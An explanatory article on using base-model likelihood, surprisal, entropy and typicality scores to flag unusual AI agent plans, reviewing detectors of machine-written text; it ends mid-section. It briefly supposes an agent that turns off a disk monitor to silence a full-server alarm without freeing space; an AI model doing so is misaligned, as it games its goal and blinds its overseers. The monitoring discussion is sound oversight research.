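# Base-model likelihood and perplexity as typicality scores for language model outputs

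## What a language model's probability says about a text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive piece of a text gives the probability of the whole text. Because the model learned from a large collection of human writing, this probability can serve as a rough measure of how typical the text is of what people write. Some programs that detect machine-written text already use such scores. The scores might also be applied to AI agents, which are language models that can act in the world by calling other programs.

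Suppose an agent must free space on a full server and writes out a plan before it acts. A reviewer wants to know whether a person with the same task would plausibly have written that plan, because an agent that learned by trial and error may have found an approach that no administrator would think of, or one that none would accept. Nobody can read a hundred thousand such plans, so a number that picks out the strange ones would be useful. The obvious candidate is the probability that a model of human writing assigns to the plan, but that probability can be low for several reasons other than strangeness.

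### From tokens to the probability of a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but other languages break into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for each token that could come next. In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and "the" then has a probability of 0.77 after "all". The probability of the two together is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

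That multiplication is the chain rule of probability, and it extends to a text of any length:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Everything before the scored text, such as the task description, is context, so the reviewer's number is the probability of the plan given the task. The same calculation applies to actions. Jurafsky and Martin explain that an agent's actions, such as a web search or a call to a calendar, are added to the set of tokens the model can generate.

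### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy on four tokens

For example, the plan "Delete the old logs" might follow a description of the full server, with each word as one token. The probabilities below are invented round numbers. A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens at every step.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probabilities of the alternatives | Entropy (bits) |
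|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1.5 |
| old | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1.75 |
| logs | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2, 1/4 | 1.5 |
| Whole plan | 1/256 | 8 | | 6.75 |

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Surprisal is in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Natural logarithms give surprisal in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Adding surprisals is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, but it avoids a product that soon becomes too small for a computer to store. The sum of the surprisals of all tokens in a text is the text's negative log-likelihood (NLL), here 8 bits or 5.5 nats.

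Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token. The mean here is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, as if the model had picked uniformly among four tokens at each step. The unit matters, because a mean of 2 nats, the example in *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025), corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4. That paper also uses "NLL" for the mean, while others use it for the sum. Some papers, such as *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026), also compute a perplexity for each token by taking the inverse of its probability. For the four tokens above, that gives 4, 2, 8 and 4. Their average is 4.5 rather than the sentence's perplexity of 4, because only surprisals add across tokens.

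Whether to use the sum or the mean depends on the purpose. A plan of 400 tokens at 2 bits each has an NLL of 800 bits, a hundred times that of the four-word plan, though it is no less typical. The mean removes this effect of length. But it also makes a single odd step harder to detect in a long, otherwise ordinary text, so *Information Value* (2023) includes the maximum surprisal among its candidate scores for an utterance, along with the total and the mean.

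All of these scores depend on the model as well as the text. In *Speech and Language Processing*, an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored the same 1.5 million further words with each. A model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. One that also used the previous word had a perplexity of 170, and one that used the previous two had 109. The test text was the same each time, so the differences came from the models. Perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, because perplexity averages over tokens and a different vocabulary can divide the same text into different tokens.

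Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token, averaged over all candidates and weighted by their probabilities. For the third token in the table, it is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. "Old" had a surprisal of 3 bits, so it was a less likely choice than average at that point. Over the whole plan, the surprisals sum to 8 bits, slightly more than the entropies, which sum to 6.75. Comparing surprisal with entropy matters more than either number alone, and it leads to the idea of a typical set, the texts whose mean surprisal is close to the entropy.

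### Why a base model stands in for human writers

A language model's probabilities are informative about human behaviour only if the model resembles human writers. The argument that it does is based on how it is trained. Developers pretrain a network on billions of tokens of running text, largely from snapshots of the web, with curated additions such as Wikipedia and books. The network predicts each token in turn, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text.

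Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early models in OpenAI's GPT series. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the output was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as an answer but a rather good guess at what comes next on a page that contains such a request.

The mathematics of pretraining points the same way. Let *p* be the distribution of human text and *m* the model. The average surprisal of human text under the model, called the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

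$$H(p,m) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m)$$

*H(p)* is the entropy of human text, which training cannot change. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log *p* − log *m* over texts drawn from *p*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training changes only this term, so training that lowers the perplexity of human text brings the model's distribution closer to that of human text.

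In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) also conclude, from a simplified model that picks every token independently, that a model with low perplexity on a set of reference texts will generate texts statistically similar to them. They make this conditional on accepting Claude Shannon's picture of language as a random sequence of tokens. The condition matters because statistical similarity to human text does not guarantee that the model assesses a server problem as an administrator would. Web pages are also an uneven sample of what people think and do. Still, a base model is trained only on what people wrote, which is not true of any later stage of training.

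### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers rarely release a base model as an agent without further training. They usually train it on instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of answers in which one is preferable, and then by reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines the score. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, and the objective as the expected reward. *Lecture 1*, from an online course on post-training, notes that gains on such checkable questions can carry over to more complex, agentic behaviour.

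This objective no longer includes human text. A solution that ends in the right answer earns the same reward whether or not a mathematician would write it that way. Human writing still influences the model through its starting point and, in some recipes, through a penalty for moving away from that point. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the same course, gives the usual form of the penalized objective as the reward minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence of the trained model from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. To estimate the divergence, developers sample outputs from the trained model, compute each output's log-probability under both models, and average the differences.

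With the penalty in place, the best possible trained model has a known formula:

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *x* is the task, *y* the output, *r* the reward, and *Z* a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, suppose the reference is a base model that would produce a certain plan once in a thousand attempts, the plan earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of the plan by *e*¹⁰, roughly 22,000, so the trained model produces it 96 percent of the time. The base model still gives the plan a probability of one in a thousand, a surprisal of about 10 bits. Scoring with the base model is attractive because it shows how rare the plan was before it was rewarded.

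In this example, the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is about 9.3 bits. Computed the other way round, over outputs of the base model, it is about 4.5 bits, so a report has to state the direction. The divergence is an average over outputs, so a reviewer judging a particular plan needs that plan's own score. If one output in ten thousand is 30 bits less likely under the base model than under the trained one, it adds 0.003 bits to the divergence, and a developer who watches only the divergence will miss it.

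Developers are increasingly dropping the penalty when they train agents. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained without a reference model. His group's recipe for terminal agents also sets β to zero, after tests in which a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Such agents don't necessarily end up far from their base models. Lambert also cites evidence that a model that learns from its own samples tends to stay near its starting point even without a penalty, though nothing in the objective keeps it there.

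### Unusual wording, unusual ideas and unpredictable content

Three different properties of a plan can produce a low probability, and the number alone does not tell them apart.

Unusual wording can lower a text's probability even when its content is typical. "Expunge the superannuated logs" describes the same act as "Delete the old logs" but will score far worse. Even a text in ordinary words is less probable than the idea it expresses, because the idea's probability is divided among all its phrasings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe this problem for multiple-choice questions, where "computer" and "PC" may both be right and each takes probability from the other. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the total probability of all the synonyms of an answer minus the probability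 of the one on the list. If ten phrasings of a plan have a probability of 3 percent each, any one of them has a surprisal of 5.1 bits, while the plan itself, at 30 percent, has a surprisal of only 1.7 bits. The gap is larger for a plan of several paragraphs, which has more paraphrases than anyone could list.

An unusual idea can be expressed in common words. For example, "Turn off the disk monitor" would stop the alarm about a full server without freeing any space. If the base model assigns this course of action a probability of 1 in 500 at the point of decision, the choice adds about 9 bits of surprisal, and the words that carry it out may add very little. Calling old logs "superannuated" could easily add more surprisal than choosing this unusual action.

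There is some reason to think that surprisal reflects ideas as well as words. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) describes a psycholinguistic account in which readers revise their beliefs about a sentence's meaning at each word, with effort equal to the word's surprisal, and cites many reading-time studies in support. But surprisal still belongs to a particular word, so a rare synonym raises it too. *Information Value* comes closer to the reviewer's concern. It measures an utterance's predictability by its distance from plausible alternatives, so a paraphrase of an expected answer need not count as surprising.

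Some content is merely hard to predict. Suppose the plan moves the logs to an encrypted archive and includes a random password of sixteen letters and digits. With 62 equally likely characters at each position, the password alone adds about 95 bits of surprisal on average, even under the best possible model. That is more than ten times the surprisal of the decision to turn off the monitor. Yet a careful administrator would choose a random password. In his introduction to Shannon's theory (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*), Weaver makes the general point that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry exactly the same amount of information. File hashes, serial numbers and measured values also raise the surprisal of a plan.

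The safety question is whether the idea itself is unusual, or whether a person with the same task, information and permissions could plausibly have chosen it. Measuring this directly would require summing the probabilities of every text that describes the same course of action, which nobody can do for a real plan. A reviewer can instead test the other two explanations of a low score, unpredictable content and unusual wording. If the surprisal is concentrated on tokens where the entropy was just as high, as with the password, the content was unpredictable and the score is no cause for concern. If a plain paraphrase of the same steps scores well, the wording caused the low score. A plan that stays improbable after both checks may be an idea that people seldom have.

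## From likelihood to typicality

A higher probability indicates a more ordinary plan only up to a point. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that the single most probable output of a translation model was often the empty string. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher et al., 2022) cites that result along with evidence that searching for the likeliest continuation of a story produces dull, generic text. A typicality score therefore has to count both unusually high and unusually low probabilities as departures, and the entropy is the natural point to measure them from.

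### The likeliest sequence of coin flips

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads. It is about 3.5 billion (9¹⁰) times as likely as any given sequence with 90 heads, because replacing each of the 10 tails with a head multiplies the probability by nine. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect that the coin lands heads more than 90 percent of the time. Only one sequence consists entirely of heads, and it comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. About 17 trillion sequences have exactly 90 heads, and together they account for 13 percent of attempts.

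Each head has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and each tail 3.322 bits, so the entropy is 0.469 bits per flip. The mean surprisal over 100 flips has a standard deviation of 0.095 bits.

| Sequence of 100 flips | Mean surprisal (bits) | Distance from the entropy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 0.152 | 3.3 too low |
| 90 heads and 10 tails, in any order | 0.469 | 0 |
| 80 heads and 20 tails, in any order | 0.786 | 3.3 too high |

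A reviewer who looked only for improbable sequences would flag the one with 80 heads and pass the one with 100, although both are equally far from the entropy.

The typical set contains the sequences whose mean surprisal is within some tolerance ε of the entropy *H*:

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\log_2 P(y_1 \dots y_N) - H \right| < \varepsilon$$

With a tolerance of 0.2 bits, the typical set of this coin consists of the sequences with 84 to 96 heads. These sequences have 97 percent of the probability but make up about a trillionth of all possible sequences. As the number of flips grows, the typical set's share of the probability approaches 100 percent for any tolerance above zero. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar coin to explain why texts sampled from a language model are almost always in its typical set, even though the most likely text is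 more probable than any text in that set.

The mean surprisal ignores order. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, ninety heads followed by ten tails scores as perfectly typical, although the sequence doesn't look random. Scored separately, the ninety heads have a surprisal 3.2 standard deviations below expectation and the ten tails 9.5 above, but the mean over all hundred flips equals the expected value. Averaging over a long agent trajectory can hide unusual stretches in the same way. Splitting the sequence exposes this pattern but not every pattern. If the coin gives nine heads and then a tail, ten times in a row, each block of ten also scores as perfectly typical.

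### The equipartition theorem for language models

Coin flips are independent of one another, and tokens are not. Information theorists have long known that the typical set also exists for some dependent processes, but their standard conditions exclude most language models. One of those conditions is that the statistics of the process stay the same over time. Mudireddy and colleagues prove a version that needs no such condition. It compares two averages over the same text of *N* tokens:

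$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_n(y_n) \qquad\qquad h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)$$

Here *pₙ* is the model's distribution for the token at position *n*, given everything before it. *ℓ* is the mean surprisal of the tokens in the text, and *h* is the mean entropy of the distributions *pₙ*. The theorem is that, for a text sampled from the model, the probability that *ℓ* and *h* differ by more than any fixed amount goes to zero as the text gets longer.

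The proof uses the gap between surprisal and entropy at each token. Whatever the earlier tokens were, the expected gap at the next one is zero, because entropy is by definition the expected surprisal. The earlier tokens also determine the earlier gaps, so knowing those gaps doesn't change the expected value of the next one. The gaps are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens depend on one another. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so the variance of the total gap grows no faster than *N*, and the variance of the mean gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/*N*. Chebyshev's inequality then implies that the mean gap is rarely far from zero when *N* is large. The proof requires only that surprisals have an upper limit, which they do if every token the model can produce has a probability above some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰.

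To decide how large a gap is suspicious, a reviewer needs a scale. Let λₙ be the standard deviation of the surprisal at position *n*, taken over all the tokens the model could have produced there. Mudireddy and colleagues combine these into a figure for the whole text and give a bound:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n^2} \qquad\qquad P\big(|\ell - h| > \alpha\lambda\big) \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

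By this bound, at most one in nine texts from the model lies more than 3λ from the model's entropy. The bound is loose. For the coin, it allows up to 9 percent of sequences to be at least 3.3 standard deviations away, while the true figure is 0.2 percent.

The bound also has a weaker basis than the theorem. Because λ depends on the text, it is random, and the derivation relies on an informal principle to treat the tokens as independent draws. This principle fails for some models, such as one that flips a biased coin until the gap exceeds 3λ and then prints the same character forever. Given enough flips, the gap is almost certain to exceed 3λ, and it then stays above it, so nearly all of the model's texts would violate the bound. The formal proof supports a similar bound in which the squared λ is averaged over everything the model might write. A developer could estimate that average by sampling.

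The resulting typicality score is (*ℓ* − *h*)/λ, the number of standard deviations by which a text's surprisal exceeds its expected value under the model. The four-word plan "Delete the old logs" had a total surprisal of 8 bits, against an expected 6.75. The standard deviation of the total is 1.09 bits, so the plan scores 1.1, which is unremarkable. Subtracting the entropy *h* also corrects for unpredictable content, such as a random password, without a separate check, but it doesn't correct for unusual wording.

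Typicality scores that measure entropy along the text itself can miss repetitive loops. When a model falls into a loop, it assigns the repetition high probability, so surprisal and entropy fall together and the score stays in the typical range. Mudireddy and colleagues sampled texts of up to 10,240 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and the mean surprisal stayed within 2λ of the entropy throughout. Yet they describe very long texts of this kind as sometimes ungrammatical, repetitive and generally poor.

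Their results on human writing matter more to a reviewer. An article from *Harper's Magazine* had a mean surprisal several λ above its entropy under Llama, so it was too unlikely to be typical. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several λ below, which made them too likely to be typical. The model had evidently memorized them, since its average entropy on the *Alice* excerpt was only 0.11 bits per token. The calculation used only roughly the hundred most likely tokens at each position, which underestimated entropy and may explain some of the article's excess. Even so, a reviewer should compare a plan's score with those of plans people wrote for similar tasks, rather than assume that human plans score close to zero.

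### Why a typical text may come from another source

The theorem implies that a long text from the model almost certainly belongs to the model's typical set, so a text far outside the set probably came from another source. But membership doesn't show that the model produced a text, because other sources can produce texts with the same average log-probability. For example, a machine that repeatedly prints nine heads and then a tail is deterministic, but under the probabilities of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, its output scores exactly at the entropy.

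*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives the general rule for two models. If model B writes a text and model A scores it, the mean surprisal settles near the cross-entropy of B under A, which is B's entropy plus the KL divergence of B from A. A source that is more predictable than A, but in a different way, can therefore have a mean surprisal under A that equals A's entropy by coincidence. The repeating machine has zero entropy, and its divergence from the coin is 0.469 bits per flip, which equals the coin's entropy.

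Mudireddy and colleagues say they have not considered whether the converse of their theorem is true, but they argue that coincidences should be rare because the typical set is a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical texts, so a text picked at random from them would almost surely fall outside it. However, no real source picks texts that way, since another model trained on the same web pages will favour many of the same texts, and an agent trained from the base model starts with exactly the base model's distribution. Mudireddy and colleagues leave the question of how much different models' typical sets overlap to experiments.

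### A two-sided test on image models

Researchers working on images ran into these problems earlier. In 2019 they found that several kinds of generative image model assigned higher likelihoods to other datasets than to their own training data. The best-known case is Glow, a model that computes an exact likelihood for any image. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as frogs and trucks, it assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Yet it never generated anything like a house number. A similar model trained on pictures of clothing assigned its highest likelihood to an entirely black image, which it never generated either.

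Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that these images were like the 100 heads, individually likely but outside the typical set. They noted that Choi and colleagues had considered the same explanation and decided it was not a crucial factor.

Their test measures how far the average NLL of a batch of images is, in either direction, from an estimate of the model's entropy. They estimated the entropy as the average NLL of the training images, which worked much better in early trials than an average over images generated by the model. To set the threshold, they drew many batches of the same size from held-out images from the training distribution, calculated the same distance for each, and took the 99th percentile. Any batch whose distance exceeds the threshold counts as foreign. The procedure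 needs no examples of foreign images.

The table gives the percentage of foreign batches that the test flagged. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, MNIST handwritten digits, NotMNIST letters, and ImageNet varied photographs. PixelCNN generates an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model generates text one token at a time. In these experiments, the false alarm rate never exceeded 5 percent on held-out images from the same dataset as the training images.

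| Model and training data | Foreign data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

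The test solved the original house-number problem, but it often needed batches of ten or more images, and a reviewer with one plan has a batch of one. A long plan contains many tokens, which should help, but a CIFAR image already consists of 3,072 numbers and the test still missed pairs of images. Likelihoods vary widely between images in the same dataset, and the test compares them all with one entropy for the whole model. Measuring the entropy along each text, as Mudireddy and colleagues do, removes some of that variation.

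Larger batches did not always help. PixelCNN gave letters and clothing nearly identical ranges of likelihood, so the test flagged letters less often than clothing. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100, a related set with more categories, the test flagged only about 20 percent of batches even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on faces, CIFAR photographs scored closer to the estimated entropy than held-out faces did, so no threshold could separate them. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the test becomes reliable with enough data unless the typical set of the foreign source lies inside the model's own. This exception is more likely for a model with higher entropy, because its typical set is larger.

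Nalisnick and colleagues call the overlap of likelihoods a fundamental limitation. Their test presumes that an input is typical until the evidence goes against it, so if the test is weak, it accepts almost every input. For safety-critical uses, they suggest presuming that an input is atypical until it is shown to be typical, and using additional datasets to build such a test.

These results come from 2019 image models, and later work treats the test as a baseline. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, applied it to a larger model trained on ImageNet. They converted the distance into a p-value, the fraction of training images with scores at least as extreme, which is also the false-alarm rate when that score is the threshold. They chose the test for its simplicity and noted that better-performing extensions already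 existed. For text, detectors have moved towards other corrections, such as comparing a passage's likelihood with its likelihood under a second model or with the likelihood of slightly altered copies.

### Human writing and judged quality

Whether people's writing is typical in this sense and whether readers prefer such writing are separate empirical questions. On the second question, Meister, Wiher and colleagues propose the expected information hypothesis: text that seems human has a total surprisal close to the entropy of natural language, and text with much more or less seems unnatural. Readers would then rate text more highly as its probability rises until its surprisal nears the entropy, but ratings would fall as probability rises further, which is the paradox in the paper's title.

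They tested the idea on stories from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and news summaries from BART, each fine-tuned for its task. They generated text by several methods, from pure sampling to searches for the most probable output. Five people rated each of 200 examples per method and task, on a scale from 0 to 7, for qualities such as fluency and accuracy. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 sampled outputs.

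Human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts were mostly far too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than those outside. But fewer than 5 percent of the rated texts fell more than one standard deviation on the improbable side, because most of the generation methods favour probable text. The study is therefore good evidence that overly probable text tends to be poorly written, but it barely tests improbable text, where a reviewer would look for strange plans. The raters also judged how texts read, not whether people would take a given course of action.

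Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, hypothesize that in human writing each word's surprisal, not just the average, is close to the entropy at its position. They argue that speakers avoid words that carry too little information because those waste effort, and words that carry too much because listeners may misunderstand. This stricter condition would exclude ninety heads followed by ten tails, since each tail's surprisal is 2.85 bits above the entropy.

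As evidence, they measured the gap between surprisal and entropy for each token of human text in three generation tasks. The gaps formed a peaked distribution centred near zero. That supports a tendency, but the strict condition is hard to satisfy, even for a model's own samples. With the 90 percent coin, the surprisal of every head is 0.317 bits below the entropy. A tolerance smaller than that excludes every possible sequence, and a tolerance between 0.317 and 2.85 bits admits only the sequence of 100 heads. A reviewer who flagged every token with a large gap would likewise flag a lot of normal text, because a token with a one in ten chance under the model should appear about one time in ten.

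The paper also introduced locally typical sampling, which uses the hypothesis to generate text. At each step, the method ranks the possible tokens by the distance between their surprisal and the entropy. It keeps the closest ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen level τ, then samples among them. In the plan "Delete the old logs", the third position had an entropy of 1.75 bits. The possible tokens there were "old", with a probability of 1/8, and three alternatives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With τ at 0.2, the method keeps only the token with probability 1/4, because its surprisal of 2 bits is closest to the entropy, and discards the rest, including the most likely token.

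Readers rated the stories about equally, whether they were written by humans or generated by any of the methods. On a scale from 1 to 5, stories generated with τ at 0.2 averaged 4.15, compared with 4.12 for human stories and 4.09 to 4.13 for the other methods, with standard errors of 0.02. In summarization, the best setting scored 4.32, slightly below the 4.35 of a method that searches for high-probability text. The clearer benefit was that repetition stayed close to the human level over a wide range of settings. The ratings are weak evidence that human writing is locally typical, since methods that ignore local typicality did about as well.

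Training on rewards further complicates the relation between probability and quality. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to match human preferences, using a learned reward to measure quality. They start from the best possible trained model under a KL penalty of strength β. An output's log-probability under that model is its log-probability under the base model plus its reward divided by β, minus a constant. In a large sample of outputs from the trained model, equipartition keeps the average of this sum close to a constant, so a higher average reward comes with a lower average log-probability under the base model. With β at 0.1, raising the average reward by 0.1 lowers that average log-probability by 1 nat, or 1.4 bits, per output. They observed the trade-off in toy models and in openly available preference-trained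 models. It applies to averages over many outputs, so a single output can still have both a high reward and a high probability under the base model.

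## What detectors of machine-written text show

Detectors of machine-written text mostly flag passages with unusually high probability under a model, because language models tend to choose more probable words than people do. A reviewer who watches for strange plans needs to find text that is too unlikely. A detector can do very well at its own task and still be useless for the reviewer's, because it tests only for surprisal below the entropy, not above it.

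*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector that scores human writing at about 1 and machine writing lower. Sequences of random tokens averaged about 1.35, so the detector confidently classified them as human. Hans and colleagues expected this because a trained model is exceedingly unlikely to produce such sequences. The "human" label therefore means only that the text is too unlikely to have come from a language model, and a plan that no person would write could also receive it.

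The detectors are still worth studying because their designers had to solve a problem that the reviewer also has, which is that the probability of a text depends on its subject as well as its author. Many of the later scores are attempts to remove the subject's influence.

### Log-likelihood, rank and entropy

The simplest detector computes a passage's mean log-likelihood, which is the mean surprisal *ℓ* with its sign reversed, and flags the passage if it exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the human text as more machine-like more often than not.

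In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) had five open models continue the first 30 tokens of human texts, then scored each continuation with the model that wrote it. Log-likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.83 on news articles, 0.82 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.95 on stories.

One weakness of log-likelihood is that it doesn't show how a token compares with its alternatives. A token with a probability of 10 percent may be the most likely candidate where many continuations are possible, or a distant second where another token has almost all the remaining probability. A token's rank among the candidates, sorted by probability, separates these cases. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built GLTR, a tool that colours each word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. They assumed that most systems generate text from the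 most likely candidates, and words outside the top 100 did appear 2.41 times as often in human texts as in machine texts. A classifier based on the four colours had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one based on average probability. With the colours, 35 students' accuracy at telling real texts from generated ones rose from 54 to 72 percent.

Averaging raw ranks works poorly because one token at rank 20,000 outweighs thousands of tokens near the top. Taking the logarithm of each rank first reduces this effect. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues on news articles, mean rank had an AUROC of 0.76 and mean log-rank had an AUROC of 0.87.

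Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are at each position, regardless of which token the author chose. Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine text to have low entropy, but Mitchell and colleagues more often found high entropy and treated that as the sign of machine text. Their test did slightly better than guessing on news and Wikipedia (0.57) but worse than guessing on stories (0.38), where human text tended to have higher entropy. Entropy alone is therefore unreliable evidence of authorship, though it proved valuable for correcting other scores.

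Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, combined log-likelihood with log-rank, on the grounds that the first measures the model's absolute confidence in a token and the second its confidence relative to the alternatives. Their log-likelihood log-rank ratio (LRR) is usually higher for machine text:

$$\text{LRR} = -\frac{\sum_n \log p_n(y_n)}{\sum_n \log r_n(y_n)}$$

Here *pₙ(yₙ)* is the probability of the token at position *n*, and *rₙ(yₙ)* is its rank. On Wikipedia paragraphs, LRR had an average AUROC of 0.89 across seven generators, compared with 0.81 for log-rank and 0.76 for log-likelihood. On news and stories, it improved on log-rank by only one or two points. The ratio is undefined if every token ranks first, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. It becomes unstable when nearly all do, as in a repetitive loop.

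### Comparing a text with altered copies

A passage about an obscure subject has a low likelihood whoever writes it. DetectGPT, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, addresses this by comparing the passage with slightly altered copies of itself:

$$d = \log P(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y}}\left[\log P(\tilde{y})\right]$$

The method makes each copy *ỹ* by blanking out two-word spans until 15 percent of the words are gone, then filling the gaps with T5, a model trained to replace missing text. It makes about 100 copies, subtracts their average log-probability from that of the original, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities. Changes to a model's own text tend to lower its probability under that model, while changes to human text can raise or lower it. The AUROC rose to 0.97 on news and stories and 0.92 on Wikipedia.

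The copies share the original's subject, so an unusual subject lowers both terms and largely cancels out. That helps a detector, but it could remove what the reviewer wants to find. Most light rewrites of "Turn off the disk monitor" keep the instruction and are about as improbable as the original. "Expunge the superannuated logs" would stand out, because nearly any replacement for "superannuated" is more probable. A score of this kind is therefore much more sensitive to strange wording than to strange ideas.

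DetectGPT is also slow, since the model has to score every copy. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, kept the passage fixed and altered only one token at a time. At each position, a sampling model proposes alternatives given the actual preceding text, and a scoring model gives their log-probabilities. Summed over the passage, these have a mean *μ̃* and a standard deviation *σ̃*, and the score is:

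$$d = \frac{\log P(y) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

The new method needs to run the scoring model on the passage only once. On the same set of news articles, it took about 4 minutes, compared with about 22 hours for DetectGPT.

If the same model does the sampling and the scoring, *μ̃* is minus the sum of the entropies along the passage. The score then equals the typicality score (*ℓ* − *h*)/λ of Mudireddy and colleagues with its sign reversed. Bao and colleagues did not expect that adding two familiar baselines, the likelihood and entropy scores, would give competitive accuracy. With the generator as the scoring model, the average AUROC over five generators was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for DetectGPT.

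In their experiments, human passages scored close to 0 and machine passages around 3. When one model both proposes and scores the tokens, unadjusted samples from it should also average zero, by the same reasoning as the equipartition proof. A score near 3 therefore suggests that the generator favored likely tokens more than plain sampling would, as many text generators do. Machine origin is an inference from that preference for likely tokens.

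In practice, a detector rarely has access to the model that wrote the text. Bao and colleagues tested this situation by scoring ChatGPT and GPT-4 outputs with GPT-Neo, a much smaller open model. Averaged over news, stories and biomedical answers, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4, and plain log-likelihood had 0.94 and 0.82. DetectGPT, which compares a text with altered copies of it, did worse than plain log-likelihood, with 0.82 and 0.62.

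### Binoculars and a strange prompt

A detector usually sees an answer without the prompt that produced it. Hans and colleagues give the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer introduces "Dr. Capy Cosmos", who studies black holes. "Capybara" and "astrophysics" in one sentence are unsurprising given the prompt but very surprising without it. The passage's raw perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector that relied on perplexity would have classified it as human.

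Binoculars divides the observed surprisal by the surprisal to be expected at the same positions:

$$B = \frac{-\sum_n \log q_n(y_n)}{-\sum_n \sum_v p_n(v)\,\log q_n(v)}$$

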